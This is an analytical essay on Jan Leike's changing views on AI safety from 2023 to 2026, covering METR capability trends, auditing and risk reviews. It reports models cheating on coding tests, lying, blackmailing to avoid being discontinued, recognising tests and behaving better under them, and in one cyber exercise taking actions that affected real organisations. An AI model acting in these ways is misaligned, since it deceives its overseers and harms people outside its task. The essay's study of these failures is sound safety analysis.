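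The phrase about products is the closest Leike has come to repeating his 2023 tweet, which asked whether the whole economy should depend on LLMs. In 2024, however, he was objecting to how OpenAI divided its staff and computers. OpenAI could have satisfied him by giving his team more of both while selling GPT-4 to anyone who wanted it, and he named no product that it should have held back.

Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A day later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement. They pointed to the work done to release GPT-4 safely and said they would delay a release if a model did not meet their safety standard. They did not answer the complaint about computing power. In this exchange it was they, rather than Leike, who raised deep integration. They predicted that models would become more deeply integrated with the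 world and would act on users' behalf, and that doing this safely would take an enormous amount of groundwork.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to continue the same research. Later that year he told TIME that the field had made good progress on scalable oversight, meaning techniques that help people give better feedback on AI work too complex for them to judge on their own.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Leike called it the most aligned frontier model yet and added that it often recognised when someone was testing it. The second remark weakens the first, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

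### Solvable or merely unsolved

Around the start of 2026 Leike wrote an essay called *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had spent part of 2025 worrying about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting results. Developers were using far more of it, and some researchers expected it to produce models that secretly pursued their own goals. The early signs were bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being discontinued. Leike wrote a nervous memo to his colleagues, which he says "didn't age well".

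Leike changed his mind because of automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate LLM judges the result. Scores for Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and September 2025 and again by November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best. Fairly simple changes to the training data and prompts had cut blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero. He called auditing very imperfect but the best measure available.

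He also wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced. He expected that many current methods would no longer work the same way once models did things people couldn't follow, and he considered that problem unsolved. He proposed the old Superalignment plan of having an AI system do the alignment research. He argued that people could check its work because alignment research is their own field.

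The weak point is fuzzy tasks, Leike's term for tasks with no clear test of success. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on the hard ones without much progress, and alignment research is a hard fuzzy task. He suggested focusing on the parts researchers can measure, letting models try many ideas, and having them replicate the most interesting results several times.

The essay describes an LLM deeply integrated into Leike's own workplace, though it gives no advice to customers. Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running the audits and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike had told GPT-4's users to keep a fallback, but it is hard to see what fallback his own colleagues would have other than working much more slowly.

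One reader's comment on the essay made essentially the same point as the last sentence of the tweet. The reader argued that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this stops working if one model, or a few similar ones, does most of the research. The mistakes would also be hard to isolate, because a model makes small judgements throughout a project, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. This is a serious objection to Leike's plan, because both the replications and the audits could have models checking others with the same blind spots. The essay doesn't address correlated errors at all, which is surprising given Leike's warning in the tweet.

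Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, adapting it from an internal document. He thanked Leike, among others, for comments. Hubinger also thought most current LLMs were pretty well aligned. He found it a close call whether he would rather trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what a typical person would. But he argued that the hard parts were still to come: overseeing systems whose work people can't check, and training models on long tasks in which seeking power helps them succeed.

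Leike and Hubinger agree about the present and mostly about what remains to be done, but they differ over how reassuring the evidence from 2025 is. Leike thinks there is a decent chance the fixes will keep working, because they did so as reinforcement learning grew. Hubinger puts less weight on success with models that people can still supervise. Leike has better data than he had in 2023, but all of it comes from such models, so it can't settle the disagreement. Neither essay is about how far businesses should depend on today's models.

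### Anthropic's pause

Leike seems to have made no public statement in 2026 about pausing AI, deploying it or integrating it into the economy. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Leike's employer, Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making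 later models more capable.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused general release. But Amodei's own words are about training, which makes this a small, voluntary version of what the pause letter had asked for. Like the letter, it did not restrict the use of existing models.

Leike had worried in 2023 that commercial pressure would make even a short delay hard to sustain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But one day's share price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

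### Are the models still immature?

When Leike posted the tweet, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that took a skilled person roughly five minutes. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

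In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With that error, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even the low end is more than a hundred times GPT-4's horizon.

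A retailer can't run its billing on software that works half the time. On a curve of the kind METR fits, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. Then b is about 0.86, and the model reaches 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the curve may not hold at the extremes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But the example shows how a model can do days of skilled work and still be unreliable at small jobs.

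Those failures vary by task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. This supports Leike's advice to play with a model before relying on it, since a firm can find out which of its own tasks fall into each group.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can mostly score them. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests, according to METR's *Notes*. The November report included some less tidy work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot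 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI came closest to testing reliability at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's operations. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of overall capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is a single employer with demanding work, and a model that falls short there might still do easier work well, such as answering refund emails.

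The description "quite immature" is therefore out of date for software and other work that a firm can check automatically. It still fits work where mistakes are hard to spot, which is also where a firm most needs the model to be right.

### Does anyone understand how they work?

Progress on Leike's other complaint, that nobody understood LLMs, has been slower. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can now answer some narrow questions. Anthropic used interpretability to study the problem Leike had mentioned with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its habit of recognising tests. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that went with recognising a test, suppressed them, and checked whether the model behaved worse. Leike concluded in *Alignment is not solved* that recognising tests affected the scores, but that the effect was small compared with the overall improvement.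 With the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic traced much of the habit to one set of training data and removed that data. The finished model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less.

Nobody had this kind of understanding of GPT-4 in March 2023, but it covers only one behavior. A retailer couldn't use it to learn why the model refused a particular refund. It also didn't end the problem. In a study that METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

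In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, an outside organization, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

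The review was fairly light because the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It concerns catastrophes, so it doesn't directly address billing errors. But limited capability becomes less reassuring each time the time horizon doubles. If models mature faster than people learn to understand them, the ignorance Leike complained about matters more than it did in 2023, even though people now understand models better.

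A case from the summer shows how test scores can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, so ordinary customers wouldn't have seen the same rate. The behaviour was also different from the blackmail that Leike's team had largely eliminated. Still, few people would have predicted a rate of one run in five from the reassuring audit scores of 2025.

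### How consistent has Leike been?

A sympathetic account would find the caution of Leike's tweet in everything he said and did afterward. He regretted that OpenAI hadn't waited a little longer with ChatGPT, and he left the company over its priorities. When he praised Anthropic's new model, he also mentioned the main reason to doubt that praise. The title of his most optimistic essay begins with a warning.

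A less sympathetic account would note that Leike has spent most of the time since at Anthropic, another company that sells models for use throughout the economy. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). He doesn't seem to have asked again whether such wide use is wise, even after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in June.

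The sympathetic account is right about his caution, but most of its evidence concerns what developers should do before they release a model or build a stronger one. The charge of hypocrisy is also weak, because Leike never opposed selling models and said in 2023 that he was glad so many people could try them. But he has dropped the question about the economy as a whole. His research may make each model safer to depend on, but it doesn't affect how many firms depend on the same one. He hasn't explained why he dropped the question. He may think somebody else at Anthropic should address it, or he may find it awkward to raise about his employer's customers.
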